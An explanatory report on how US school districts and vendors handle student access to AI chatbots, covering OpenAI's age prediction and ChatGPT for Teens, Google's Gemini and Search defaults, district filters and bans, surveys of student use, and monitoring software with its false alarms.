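OpenAI's free ChatGPT workspace for teachers excludes students. Its new version for teenagers runs on personal accounts that schools can't manage, so a district can't issue it to a ninth-grade class. Houston's students use an education version through school accounts under the district's own contract, so other districts may also be able to negotiate access for minors.

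OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the product is for ages 13 to 17 and for learning outside the classroom. Its Study Mode asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer. If a student seems to be trying to get the chatbot to do an assignment for her, a reminder can redirect her to Study Mode, and she or her parents can set hours when it is on by default. The product also has stricter content rules and is not allowed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings.

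According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026), parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, turn off image generation or voice, and control whether OpenAI trains on the conversations, but they can't read them. Teachers have no equivalent controls, so they can't require Study Mode for a homework assignment or tell whether a student had it on. Study Mode may not have helped much anyway, since Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the new version still did children's homework for them.

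### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

On a school account, the school can tell the vendor who is a minor. On a personal account, the vendor has only what the user typed at sign-up, and an 11-year-old can type any birth year she likes. OpenAI's answer is age prediction, an estimate from account and usage signals of whether a user is under 18. It began rolling this out on consumer accounts in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and the company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, describe the process:

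1. **Signals.** The system looks at the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use and the general topics of conversation.
2. **Estimate.** A model uses these signals to judge whether the account probably belongs to someone under 18. It can override a stated birth date, and the estimate can change later, so an account may move into the teen version after months in the adult one.
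3. **Default.** If OpenAI isn't confident about the age or lacks information, it applies the safer experience, which means the teen protections.
4. **Appeal.** An adult whom the system has moved to the teen version can prove her age to Persona, an outside verification company, with a live selfie or a government ID. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Once she has verified, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops estimating her age.

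OpenAI promised in January that adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to correct a mistaken age estimate. But according to its help page, only adults whom a new estimate has moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time. For other users, the option depends on the account.

An adult wrongly given the teen version has reason to appeal, but a 15-year-old given the adult version has every reason to keep quiet, so OpenAI will hear far more about the first kind of error. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports such complaints from adults, some of whom saw having to prove their age as an invasion of privacy.

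In its descriptions of age prediction, OpenAI acknowledges mistakes but gives no error rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports the best available figure secondhand, citing the Wall Street Journal: the system at times misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that rate across all of them would put roughly 12 million in the adult version. The figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI said in January that it was still refining the model, so the current rate could be quite different.

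The rate for minors is only half of what matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the system detects 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults:

| | Gets the teen version | Gets the adult version |
|---|---|---|
| 200 minors | 180 | 20 |
| 800 adults | 40 | 760 |

The system's error rate for adults is half its rate for minors, but it misjudges twice as many adults because there are four times as many of them. Nearly one in five accounts in the teen version belongs to an adult. OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence. If that raised detection to 95 percent but doubled the share of adults flagged, then out of every 1,000 users, 10 minors instead of 20 would get the adult version, and 80 adults instead of 40 would have to show their faces or IDs to leave the teen version.

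The numbers would be different in a high school, because nearly all its students are minors. If the system still detects 90 percent of minors, about 100 of every 1,000 students under 18 would get the adult version. The real number should be lower, because teenagers who give their true age at sign-up get the teen version regardless of the estimate. Most of the students it misses will have lied about their age, and probably more will be 17 than 13, because a 17-year-old's habits look more like an adult's.

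Age prediction also does little to enforce the minimum age of 13. OpenAI says the system estimates whether a user is under 18 and places flagged accounts in the teen version. If the system works, an 11-year-old who claims to be 20 may therefore get a product meant for ages 13 to 17. That is better than the adult version, but a parent who has heard that ChatGPT checks ages might expect it to keep the child out.

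### Grades and the two age bands

Schools know their students' ages and grades, so they don't need to estimate age. But Google gives administrators of school accounts only two labels, "Some or all users are under 18 years of age" and "All users are 18 or older." In primary and secondary schools, Google treats anyone without a label as under 18. If an administrator forgets to set a teacher's label, the teacher gets restricted services, which is a much better mistake than giving a child the adult ones.

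Administrators can apply the label to an organizational unit, a group of accounts that share settings, and can switch Gemini on or off for each unit. They can easily set up New York's cutoff by putting everyone through eighth grade in units where Gemini is off. They can also set up Katy's first step, but not its seventh-grade rule, because the age settings have no option for allowing use "only when a teacher directs it" during a lesson. The district can either switch Gemini on for all its seventh-graders and rely on teachers to limit its use, or leave it off and lose the directed use.

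Districts can use grade-by-grade units to control which students get the chatbot, but not how it responds to them. Even if a district phases in access over six grades, the same content rules apply to every student under 18. Common Sense Media found that a 5-year-old and a 17-year-old received the same responses.

The upper end of the age band causes smaller problems. A senior who turns 18 remains a minor on her school account until an administrator reclassifies her as an adult, while her personal ChatGPT account should switch to the adult version once a verified birth date shows she is 18. Administrators also need to be careful when relabeling an adult as under 18, because after 30 days Google begins deleting data from services the person can no longer use.

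Privacy is a good reason to keep age data this crude. A company can't leak a birth date it never collected, and children can't easily judge what they are giving away. Google goes further on children's personal accounts by not offering users under 13 its setting for keeping activity. Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* credits the personal version with protecting privacy by not remembering conversations, but notes that this version doesn't remember a child's age either, so its answers can be too sophisticated or contradict each other.

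Privacy is a weak reason, though, for having only two age bands in school accounts. Administrators already label whole units of students. A third label for "grades 6 to 8" would need no birth dates, and it would reveal little about any one child that the school's other data doesn't. In Classroom, Gemini also works from course materials, and a worksheet on seventh-grade fractions indicates roughly how old the students are. Google already treats under-13s differently from older teenagers in personal accounts, so it can evidently divide ages more finely when it wants to.

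The work involved is the more likely obstacle to adding age bands. Each new band would need its own rules on sex, drugs, violence and reading level, which Google would have to test and take responsibility for when they failed. Parents in different districts would also disagree about what a sixth-grader should read. These are understandable reasons for a company to prefer two bands, but they have little to do with protecting data.

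To avoid collecting an ID from everyone, OpenAI estimates users' ages from what they talk about and when they are awake, which may well reveal more than a birth year would. A user who objects can verify her age through Persona where that option is available. Persona deletes her selfie or ID within seven days without passing it to OpenAI, but OpenAI does receive a date of birth or an age estimate. Adults may have no other option. A school could confirm a student's age band without behavioral analysis or an ID check, but ChatGPT for Teens doesn't run on school accounts.

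### A 12-year-old and a 14-year-old

Take a 12-year-old in seventh grade and her 14-year-old brother in ninth. Before their school applies any rule of its own, the vendors would treat them like this:

| Product | 12-year-old | 14-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, school account | Available if the district turns it on | Available on the same terms, with the same content rules |
| Gemini, personal account | A version for under-13s, with no saved activity | Gemini with added content filters for minors |
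| Copilot, school account | No access | Available if the district turns it on |
| ChatGPT, personal account | Too young, though a false birth date may get her in | ChatGPT for Teens, unless he claims to be an adult and the system believes him |
| Claude | No access | No access |

In New York City, the sister can't use Gemini at school even though Google would allow it. Her brother is old enough under the city's policy, but Gemini isn't one of the five high school pilots, so he probably can't use it either. Under the old Los Angeles rule, he could have used approved tools after completing his digital citizenship lessons, while she would have had to wait until her birthday. Since September, neither of them has been allowed to use those tools.

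Katy's rule produces the oddest result. Suppose the district has approved both Gemini and Copilot, and the sister's teacher directs the class to use a chatbot. Everyone can use Gemini, but if the teacher picks Copilot, the sister has to sit out while classmates who have turned 13 do the exercise, even though Katy's own rule treats them all the same. The teacher would presumably choose Gemini, the product with the lower age limit, because every student can use it.

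At home, the brother's access may depend on the age he gave when he signed up years ago. If he opened a ChatGPT account at 11 and claimed to be 18, OpenAI's records would now list him as 21. He would get the adult version until OpenAI estimated that he was under 18. His school could not tell which version he had used for his homework.

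## Blocking and switching off chatbots

A district that bans chatbots still has to keep students from opening them on its laptops, and the right method depends on how students reach the AI. A web filter can block a chatbot's own website. An administrator can switch off a service the district gets through its school accounts. If the AI is built into a reading program, often only the publisher can remove it.

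### Filters, settings and vendors

A web filter checks each address that a student's device requests against a database of websites sorted into categories, such as gambling or games. The filter company maintains the database, and the district chooses which categories to block. If there is a category for "AI tools", the district can block many chatbots at once. But new chatbots may not be in the database yet, and some sites fit more than one category. Canva, for example, is a graphics program that includes generative AI. A district that blocks AI tools will leave Canva's AI available if the filter company lists the program under design, but will stop students from using Canva even to make posters if the company lists it under AI.

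Administrator controls apply to accounts. If a district switches Gemini off for ninth grade, ninth-graders can't use it anywhere with their school accounts, but the setting has no effect on ChatGPT. Administrators can easily make mistakes because, in Google's system, a group's setting overrides an organizational unit's. For example, a student whose grade has Gemini off could get it back by joining a robotics group that has it on.

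A district often needs the vendor's cooperation to switch off AI built into a product, and it can secure that cooperation in the contract. New York City hasn't published its list of the 38 products in which it is disabling AI features, so a teacher who finds an AI button in a classroom program can't tell whether the city missed it, allowed it, or lost track of it after an update.

Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that districts announcing a "ban" probably mean they are turning off chatbots and tools that write a student's essay or solve a math problem. Lee expects edge cases, since some translation and text-to-speech programs also use generative AI. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parent group that wants limits on AI in schools, called it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try to limit AI because it is everywhere. Clancy also thinks restrictions can push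 companies to remove their products' worst features.

### The Los Angeles block

The Los Angeles school district used a filter to stop students from opening generative AI tools on district laptops and tablets. Staff told the first meeting of a new AI committee about the block in early September 2026. It covers an estimated 378,000 students and lasts for the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews its policies, according to *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026).

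Dale reports that on the district's Chromebooks, the filtering program Lightspeed blocks every website and app it categorizes as an AI tool. The district has a comparable program for tablets. The block also applies on a personal device when a student is signed in to her district profile, but she can avoid it by switching to her own profile. The district has no policy against using AI for schoolwork on a personal profile.

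The announcement surprised board members and parents. In June the board had voted for strict limits on screen time but set none on AI. It created the committee to recommend an AI policy for approval by the following year, but staff blocked everything before the committee first met. Nick Melvoin, one of three board members on the committee, looked at the faces in the room and said, "I don't think it's well-publicized." The chair, Kelly Gonez, was also surprised but largely agreed with the decision, and she didn't expect the pause to be permanent. Parents from the advocacy group Schools Beyond Screens had come to ask for a moratorium and changed their remarks at the podium to thank the district instead.

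Staff evidently didn't need a board vote to change a filter setting, so this kind of ban is quick to impose, but a later administrator could lift it just as quietly.

The September block didn't remove the AI-written summaries in Google Search. Los Angeles first told students not to interact with them. That instruction is hard to follow because the summaries appear at the top of the page and, as Klein points out, students can't easily "unsee" an answer.

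### How Gemini arrived in Google Classroom

A few weeks before Los Angeles switched chatbots off, Google had made one available to many more students. Gemini in Classroom is a tab in Google Classroom where a student can turn course materials into flashcards or practice quizzes. She can also pick an assignment, and Gemini then works from its title, instructions and materials. The change happened in stages:

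1. **Before August 2026.** In an earlier version of the help page Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, the company limited the feature to users whom the school had designated as 18 or older. It was on by default for them.
2. **June.** Google announced that it would open the feature to all ages. The newsletter post *Why This School Year Is Different* gives the date as June 25, when many schools were finishing for the summer.
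3. **August 4.** In a notice to administrators, Google (2026) gave the rollout dates and explained the settings.
4. **August 10 and 17.** The rollout began on the web on the first date and on mobile devices a week later.

Not every student got the tab. According to the August notice and Google's current help page, all of these conditions must hold:

- The school has one of three editions of Google's education software (Fundamentals, Standard or Plus), and Gemini is available in its region and language.
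- Classroom lists the user as a student.
- The setting called Gemini in Classroom is on for her unit or group.
- The Gemini app, Gemini Notebook or both are also on for her.

Google changed the default for the third condition. Gemini in Classroom is now on for students of all ages unless an administrator switches it off. If an administrator had already switched it off for students, it stayed off. The table shows the result for a 13-year-old whose school meets the first two conditions:

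| Gemini in Classroom setting | Gemini app | Gemini Notebook | Does the tab appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changed | On | Off | Yes |
| Never changed | Off | On | Yes |
| Never changed | Off | Off | No |
| Switched off earlier | On | On | No, but she can still open the other two services directly |

The promise to leave existing "off" settings alone probably protected fewer districts than it seems to. Until the summer, minors couldn't use Gemini in Classroom at all, so administrators had little reason to switch it off for them. A district that wanted the feature for teachers but not for children would have kept the setting as it was, which after August 10 gave the feature to students who already had the Gemini app.

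Press accounts differ on whether minors already had the Gemini app. Jiang describes Gemini as limited to adult students until August, but Torney writes in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that the change affected only schools that had already given students the app or Gemini Notebook. Google's documents mostly resolve this disagreement. The age limit of 18 applied to the Classroom feature, while the app was a separate service that administrators could already enable for teenagers in 2024. In 2025, Google announced in *5 new ways we're helping students and young people learn and grow* that the app would soon be available to younger students' accounts. Some minors therefore had the app before August, and the August change placed it alongside their homework in Classroom.

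Google describes these students as ones who had "already been granted access" by their administrator. Neither the notice nor the help page says whether the app was on or off by default for minors, so it isn't clear how many administrators had actively chosen it. Torney writes that Google announced a plan to turn it on by default at the start of the 2025 school year but didn't follow through. But a notice to New York State schools described a period for opting out. Some districts may therefore have got the app because nobody opted out in time, in which case their administrators didn't actively grant access.

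Google replied to complaints about the rollout that it had announced the change in June, which gave schools time to prepare, and that administrators can turn Gemini off at any time. Both points are true, though the detailed notice came only six days before the rollout. Michael Martin, a high school principal in Ohio, told Jiang that he had learned of the change from a news story. Several administrators told the New York Times that they found out only afterward, according to Torney. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, objected that schools normally take time to weigh a new tool before adopting it, but this time had to decide almost immediately.

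Microsoft gives schools that time by shipping Copilot switched off for school students, so nothing changes for them if an administrator misses the announcement. In August, an administrator who missed Google's announcement could have given a whole elementary school access to a chatbot. Tammy Wincup, who runs Securly, described the search for every place where students can reach Gemini as "whack-a-mole." Securly sells online safety services to schools, so it benefits from this worry, but the table above does show three settings for what a parent would think of as one chatbot.

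On November 3, Google said it would reverse the default. Its head of education announced new controls for schools in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom will be "entirely off" for school students until an administrator turns them on, according to the text quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026). Critics of the August rollout had asked for this change, but Google also applied the same rule to its search engine, which started a bigger argument.

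### AI answers in Google Search

Google Search has two generative AI features. AI Overviews are summaries above the ordinary links, and AI Mode lets users ask a chatbot questions from the search page. About three-quarters of American teens and tweens use or interact with AI summaries in search results, according to a Common Sense Media finding cited in LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (2026).

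In July 2026, when Common Sense Media rated these features an "unacceptable risk" for children, schools had no setting that removed them and kept the links. The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk* reported that a school could get rid of the AI only by blocking Google Search altogether. The obvious settings didn't help:

- **Switching off Gemini** removed the separate chatbot but left the AI in Search, as eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* explains.
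- **SafeSearch** filters or blurs explicit content. Google doesn't list it as a way to disable AI answers.
- **Switching off the Search service** for a school account doesn't block Search. According to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, people with the service off can still use AI Overviews, much as if they had signed out.

A school administrator wrote in *Feature Request*, a post on Google's forum, that Google's support staff had confirmed that no existing control could restrict AI Mode. The school had already blocked the Gemini app, but students could still reach AI Mode, a similar chatbot, from a button on every search page.

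Web filters have trouble blocking Google's AI answers because Google generates them inside the results page. xFanatical, which sells a blocking extension, says this is why the administrator console can't remove them. The company has a commercial interest in that explanation, but it is consistent with Google's own documents. A filter that works by category classifies the page as Google Search whether or not it includes an AI summary.

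Google has since announced a control that lets schools block Search, but not its AI features alone. From January, according to LA School Report, Google plans to block Search for school students until an administrator turns it on, with AI Overviews and AI Mode included. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, said a school that "simply wants AI off" can choose not to have Search at all. Students there will see a message from their school that Search isn't available.

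Early reports made the choice sound even narrower. ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) and CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) both reported that schools refusing Google's AI tools would lose Search. Google clarified the same day that a school can turn off Gemini and Gemini Notebook and keep Search. The options are therefore these:

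| What a school wants | Can it have this under Google's plan? |
|---|---|
| Search and Gemini | Yes |
| Search with AI answers, but no Gemini | Yes |
| Search without AI answers | No |
| Neither Search nor Gemini | Yes |

To explain the missing option, Phillips told the New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated." That probably isn't the whole explanation, even if it describes how Google builds Search now. Google Search worked without AI summaries for most of its history. Google is also piloting a version for student accounts that guides students through homework questions step by step instead of giving the answer, so it can already change what Search shows them. An AI-free version would take work and reduce the use of Google's AI, and Google seems more unwilling than unable to offer one.

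Some districts have removed the summaries themselves. Fairfax County in Virginia developed a browser plug-in to remove them, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). In Los Angeles, members of Schools Beyond Screens spoke at a meeting of the board's AI committee on Friday, November 13, and by Monday the summaries had disappeared from district devices. This time the district made no formal announcement. Parents worked out that the summaries were gone by sending the group videos of laptop screens, and the district then confirmed it. The district called the suspension temporary and was probably using a third-party tool.

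These workarounds let a district have search results without the summary box. But because they remove part of a web page, they can stop working whenever Google redesigns the page. It also isn't clear that they will still be useful in January, when a district will have to turn on Search, including its AI features, before a workaround can remove the summary box.

New York's mayor and other critics accused Google of pressuring schools to use AI. Gonez called the plan a "very cynical effort" to hold districts "hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). By early December, Chicago was also resisting, and software companies were competing to sell districts a workaround (Altavena, 2026, *A big fight over a little box of text*). Some districts are considering switching search engines or dropping Google's products entirely. Switching search engines is much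 easier, since many schools also depend on Google for laptops, email and classwork.

The dispute gives Clancy's argument some support. About two months after the bans in the two largest districts, Google announced that it would turn its chatbot off by default for all school students, including those in districts that had never complained, but it made no concessions on Search.

### Whether students stop using chatbots

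A working block keeps chatbots off school laptops during class, which is useful to a teacher who wants students to draft an essay without AI. But the most direct evidence suggests that bans haven't done much to reduce students' overall use of AI for schoolwork.

The University of Southern California's *Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway* describes a November 2025 survey of a nationally representative sample of over 1,000 adults and 348 teenagers living in their households. About a third of the teenagers said their school banned AI completely, and half said it had rules on when they could use it.

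Two-thirds of the teenagers used AI for schoolwork, with 40 percent of the whole group using it once or twice a week and 26 percent more often. The researchers found "just as much use in schools with bans as in those without." Because teenagers might not admit to breaking a rule, the researchers also asked how often their friends used AI for schoolwork "even when they are not supposed to." Over 40 percent said most or all of their friends did.

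The survey is good evidence that many students under a ban use AI anyway. It is weaker evidence that bans have no effect, partly because the groups are small. If 116 teenagers reported a ban and 232 didn't, and about two-thirds of each group used AI, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.67 × 0.33 × (1/116 + 1/232)) ≈ 0.053,

or 5.3 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is about twice that, so a ban that cut the share of users from 70 to 62 percent could easily have escaped notice. The real margin is probably wider, because this calculation treats the teenagers as a simple random sample.

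The survey also compared schools at only one point in time. Schools where students already used AI heavily may have been more likely to ban it, so bans could have reduced use even if students at schools with and without them used AI equally. The survey relied on teenagers to report whether their schools had bans, and some of these may have been handbook rules that no filter enforced. It also took place almost a year before Los Angeles blocked AI on its devices.

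The most important point for judging filters is that the researchers asked about AI use for schoolwork wherever it happened. If a school stopped all use in class and its students used chatbots at home instead, it could look the same in these results as a school with no ban. The results don't suggest that bans prevent cheating either. About one in five teenagers listed generating writing for homework among their top three uses of AI, and this share didn't vary with the school's policy.

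That leaves much of the enforcement to parents, who seem to know little about their children's AI use or the school's rules. Only 9 percent of the teenagers' parents thought their child regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 52 percent were unsure what the school's rules were. (About a third of the adults were grandparents, siblings or other relatives, but the researchers call them all parents.) A district that relies on families to limit chatbots at home would first have to tell them the rules.

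A block on school devices is also likely to affect students unequally. In Los Angeles, a student with her own laptop can close her district profile and ask a chatbot to explain a chemistry problem, but a classmate whose only computer is a district Chromebook can't use it to do the same. The block therefore mainly affects students whose families can't afford a second computer. They lose homework help if chatbots provide it, and are better protected than their classmates if chatbots mostly let students avoid thinking, though there is little reason for that protection to depend on family income.

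Phones make this gap smaller. Martin told Jiang that nearly all the students at his high school already have Gemini on their smartphones, and a phone is enough to photograph a worksheet and get the answers. Writing a long essay with a chatbot is more awkward on a phone, but a determined 16-year-old can still do it. A school block probably helps children without their own phone or computer most. Most of them are in elementary school, where the case for keeping chatbots away is also strongest.

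## Supervision and review of conversations

Districts that allow chatbots often require "supervision" without explaining what the supervising adult has to do. The word covers at least three arrangements, and a school can have any one of them without the others.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | When | What the adult can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher presence | The teacher sees the screens she walks past | During the activity | Help, correct or stop the student |
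| Transcript review | An administrator, or in some products the teacher, reads saved conversations | Hours or months later | Talk to the student, call home, impose discipline |
| Automated alerts | Software scans everything, and staff see what it flags | Often within minutes, at any hour | Contact the student, a parent, a counselor or the police |

When a school district says that chatbot use is supervised, it may mean only that it keeps a record of the conversations, though a parent would probably picture a teacher looking at the screen.

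### A teacher in the room

Rules for younger students, such as those in Houston's earlier guidance and Katy's elementary schools, mostly rely on presence.

If 30 students use a chatbot for 15 minutes, a teacher who isn't interrupted has 30 seconds for each student, which is enough to read one answer and ask a question about it. Each student works unobserved for the other 14.5 minutes.

In practice the teacher may have less time than that. In several of its high school pilots, New York City Public Schools expects activities to last 10 to 15 minutes, and the teacher may spend that time with a small group. In a class of 30, a teacher working with six students is in the room with the other 24 but is deliberately not focused on them. This seems acceptable for a short grammar or math exercise, where the most likely failure is a bad hint. It would be much riskier with a chatbot that will discuss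 anything. The city's supervision rule for career courses doesn't define supervision or set a ratio.

Screen-control software lets one teacher manage more students. Google's Class tools can lock students' Chromebooks to a single program. In *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead*, Mennuti (2026) announced that teachers would soon be able to lock a class to Guided Learning, a Gemini mode that takes students through a problem with questions. Without a lock, students can switch back to ordinary Gemini at any time. Class tools require a paid edition or add-on and work only if the teacher and every student have Chromebooks.

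A lock also controls only which mode the student is in. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that Guided Learning in the school version of Gemini would still write whole essays and complete uploaded worksheets. Those tests date from January or earlier, so the mode may have improved since, but a teacher who sees 30 screens in Guided Learning can't assume that the students are doing their own work.

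### Who can read the transcripts

Administrators can read students' Gemini conversations through Google Vault, a program for searching an organization's records, often for legal cases. Google (2025) extended this access to its basic school edition in May 2025, so every edition now has it. Administrators can search prompts and responses by user and date, in up to 5,000 accounts at once, and export the results.

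Students can't do much to keep a conversation out of Vault. A district's retention rule overrides a student's own deletions, according to a June notice from Google (2026). Gemini's "temporary" chats don't appear in the student's history, but administrators can still read them, as Google's *Launch Guide* (2026) explains to schools. A 14-year-old who chooses a temporary chat could easily believe that nobody will see it.

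Ordinary teachers cannot use Vault to read students' Gemini conversations. Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app* describes Vault as a tool "for administrators and legal personnel." A district could make a teacher an administrator, but few would want to give someone with 150 students the power to search thousands of accounts.

Common Sense Media credits Google with keeping transcripts that administrators can review, but complains that administrators have "minimal ability to monitor conversations" or receive alerts. Both points are fair. Vault works well when staff are already worried about a particular student, but it doesn't help them identify which students to worry about. Staff also couldn't read every conversation. If a district's students had 20,000 chats a week and each took a minute to read, reading them all would take 333 hours a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs.

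Some chatbots made for schools, including MagicSchool, SchoolAI and Khanmigo, give teachers their own view of students' conversations. Google is moving in the same direction. Mennuti promised teachers "visibility and insights" into how each student and the whole class use assigned AI activities. In November, Phillips announced that Guided Learning was coming to Classroom.

These views could differ greatly in what they show. A summary might show a teacher that eight students are stuck on dividing fractions but leave out the one who spent the time writing about a fight at home. A full transcript would include that, but the teacher would have to find time to read it. Districts comparing products should ask whether teachers get the full text, whether they get it live, and whether it covers chats outside the assigned activity. The last question matters for Gemini because teachers can give students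 a customized version, called a Gem, but can't stop them from opening the standard chatbot instead.

### What parents can find out

Schools have no view of ChatGPT for Teens, and even parents who link their accounts can't read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the company's support staff won't provide a transcript either, but a linked parent may get a notification in three situations:

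- Trained reviewers at OpenAI identify a serious concern about self-harm.
- Reviewers identify behavior that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern.
- OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence.

The notification briefly describes the type of concern and may list places to get help. OpenAI added the alerts about violence in July 2026. According to the updated version of OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), these alerts aren't meant to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of the news, general anger or abstract questions. Those exclusions should prevent many false alarms, since a teenager's crime story can sound alarming out of context.

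Safety notifications reach only parents who have linked accounts, and a teenager can end the link at any time. OpenAI tells the parent when that happens, but the notifications stop. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, so if the parents are separated, one depends on the other to pass on a warning. OpenAI cautions that the notifications are "not real-time monitoring" and may miss some concerns.

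These parental notifications don't go to schools. A counselor would learn about one only if the parent called, even if the conversation was about something that happened at school. This makes sense for privacy, since a teenager's personal account isn't the school's business by default, but it means a district can't count ChatGPT's parental controls as part of its own supervision.

### How monitoring software works

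Districts that want alerts generally buy monitoring software, which scans what students type or view on school accounts or devices. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation, reports that thousands of districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert. Gaggle's process, as Lawrence Public Schools in Kansas and News From The States describe it, has four steps:

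1. **Scan.** An AI system checks students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, depression, drug use, bullying or violence.
2. **Review.** Gaggle's own staff look at what the system has flagged.
3. **Alert.** They notify people whom the district has chosen, at night or on weekends if the case is severe.
4. **Response.** The district decides what to do about the student.

Some companies may not have people to review what their software flags. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students for schools. Ten advertised automated flagging with AI, but only six mentioned a human review team. Twelve offered monitoring around the clock. Two provided crisis response through their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion. These counts come from the companies' descriptions of their services, and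 a district may not use every available feature.

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology, the authors' employer, which campaigns for digital privacy. Between June and August 2025, they surveyed 806 teachers and 1,018 parents of students in grades 6 to 12, along with 1,030 high school students. Eighty-nine percent of teachers and 87 percent of students said their school monitored students' online activity. Only 50 percent of parents said so, and another 25 percent weren't sure.

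Teachers at schools with monitoring also described how far it reaches:

- 90 percent said it covered school-issued devices.
- 29 percent said it covered students' personal devices.
- 39 percent said it continued outside school hours.

The survey's definition of monitoring includes recording when students log in and letting a teacher watch screens live, so fewer than 89 percent of schools may have software that raises alerts. Teachers may also not know exactly what their district has bought. Still, the gap between students and parents is too large to dismiss. It matters most at night, when a parent is likely to be the only adult nearby.

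Monitoring software can detect conversations with chatbots the district never approved, because it tracks activity on the school's device or account. Among students who talk to chatbots about personal matters, 31 percent told Laird and colleagues that they do so using a device, tool or software from their school.

Suppose a 15-year-old types a message at 9 p.m. about wanting to hurt herself. Whether an adult finds out that evening depends largely on where she types it:

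| Where she writes | Who might find out that evening |
|---|---|
| Gemini on her school account, with no monitoring software | Probably no one at school, though an administrator could find the message later in Vault |
| ChatGPT for Teens on her phone, linked to a parent's account | That parent, if OpenAI's reviewers judge the concern serious |
| ChatGPT for Teens on her phone, with no linked account | No parent receives a notification |
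| A chatbot on a school laptop with round-the-clock monitoring | The district's after-hours contact, if the software flags the message |

### False alarms

The best public figures on errors come from Lawrence. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, according to data that the Associated Press got through a public records request. Over 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

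Some of those mistakes had consequences before anyone corrected them. Officials called students in a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had flagged their pictures as nudity. The pictures had already disappeared from their school accounts, but students who had kept copies showed that the alarm was false. Natasha Torkzaban, who graduated in 2024, told Lurye that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health."

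Gaggle was an improvement on the Lawrence district's older filter, which looked for keywords. The older filter made 546,572 detections in the period after Gaggle launched, most of them false because it couldn't take account of context, an official said in the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has inundated district*. But Gaggle also flagged students who were writing about their struggles in college essays. Chatbots probably make context harder to judge, since students use them to ask about coursework such as the suicides in *Romeo and Juliet* and poison gas in the First World War.

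Even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. Here is an illustrative week with invented numbers. Students have 20,000 chats, of which 10 show real danger. The software catches 90 percent of the dangerous chats and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous chats | 9 | 1 |
| 19,990 harmless chats | About 200 | About 19,790 |

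Staff receive about 209 alerts a week, and only 4 percent of them are real. If each takes 15 minutes to check, the district needs 52 hours of staff time, which is more than one full-time job. Reviewers will see about 22 false alarms for every real alert and may start to skim.

A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but misses more dangerous chats. If it cut wrongful flags to 0.1 percent of harmless chats but caught only 70 percent of the dangerous ones, staff would get 7 real alerts and about 20 false ones. That load would be much more manageable, but they would miss three students in danger instead of one. The choice between these settings shouldn't be left to a vendor's default.

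Lawrence officials thought more than a third of the district's alerts deserved attention, much better than 4 percent. Gaggle's reviewers had presumably thrown out many false alarms before the district saw them. The two percentages also don't measure the same thing, because an incident can deserve attention without involving real danger. The Lawrence data cover only what Gaggle flagged, so they can't be used to tell how many students in trouble it missed.

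Gaggle claims to have scanned 28 billion items between 2018 and 2023, flagged 162 million for review and saved an "estimated" 5,790 lives, according to News From The States. That is about 28,000 flagged items for each life. That much flagging might be justified if the estimate is right, but nobody can observe what would have happened without an alert. Companies closely guard their false-alarm rates, so the public generally learns them only where a school has kept its own count.

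### From an alert to the police

At least one student's question to a chatbot has led to an arrest. In the fall of 2025, a 13-year-old at Southwestern Middle School in DeLand, Florida, used a school laptop to ask ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class. Gaggle's system flagged the question, according to Gizmodo's *Teen arrested after asking ChatGPT how to kill his friend, police say*. The alert went immediately to the police officer assigned to the campus, according to Euronews' *Florida teenager arrested after asking ChatGPT how to kill his friend* (2025). The boy told deputies that he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him, according to local television reporting quoted in Muffett's *Florida student asks ChatGPT how to kill his friend*.

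An adult had to check on that message at once, and a school that ignored it would be hard to defend. That doesn't settle whether a 13-year-old should go to jail after saying it was a joke. Where the alert was sent may have influenced that decision, because police officers and counselors can respond in different ways.

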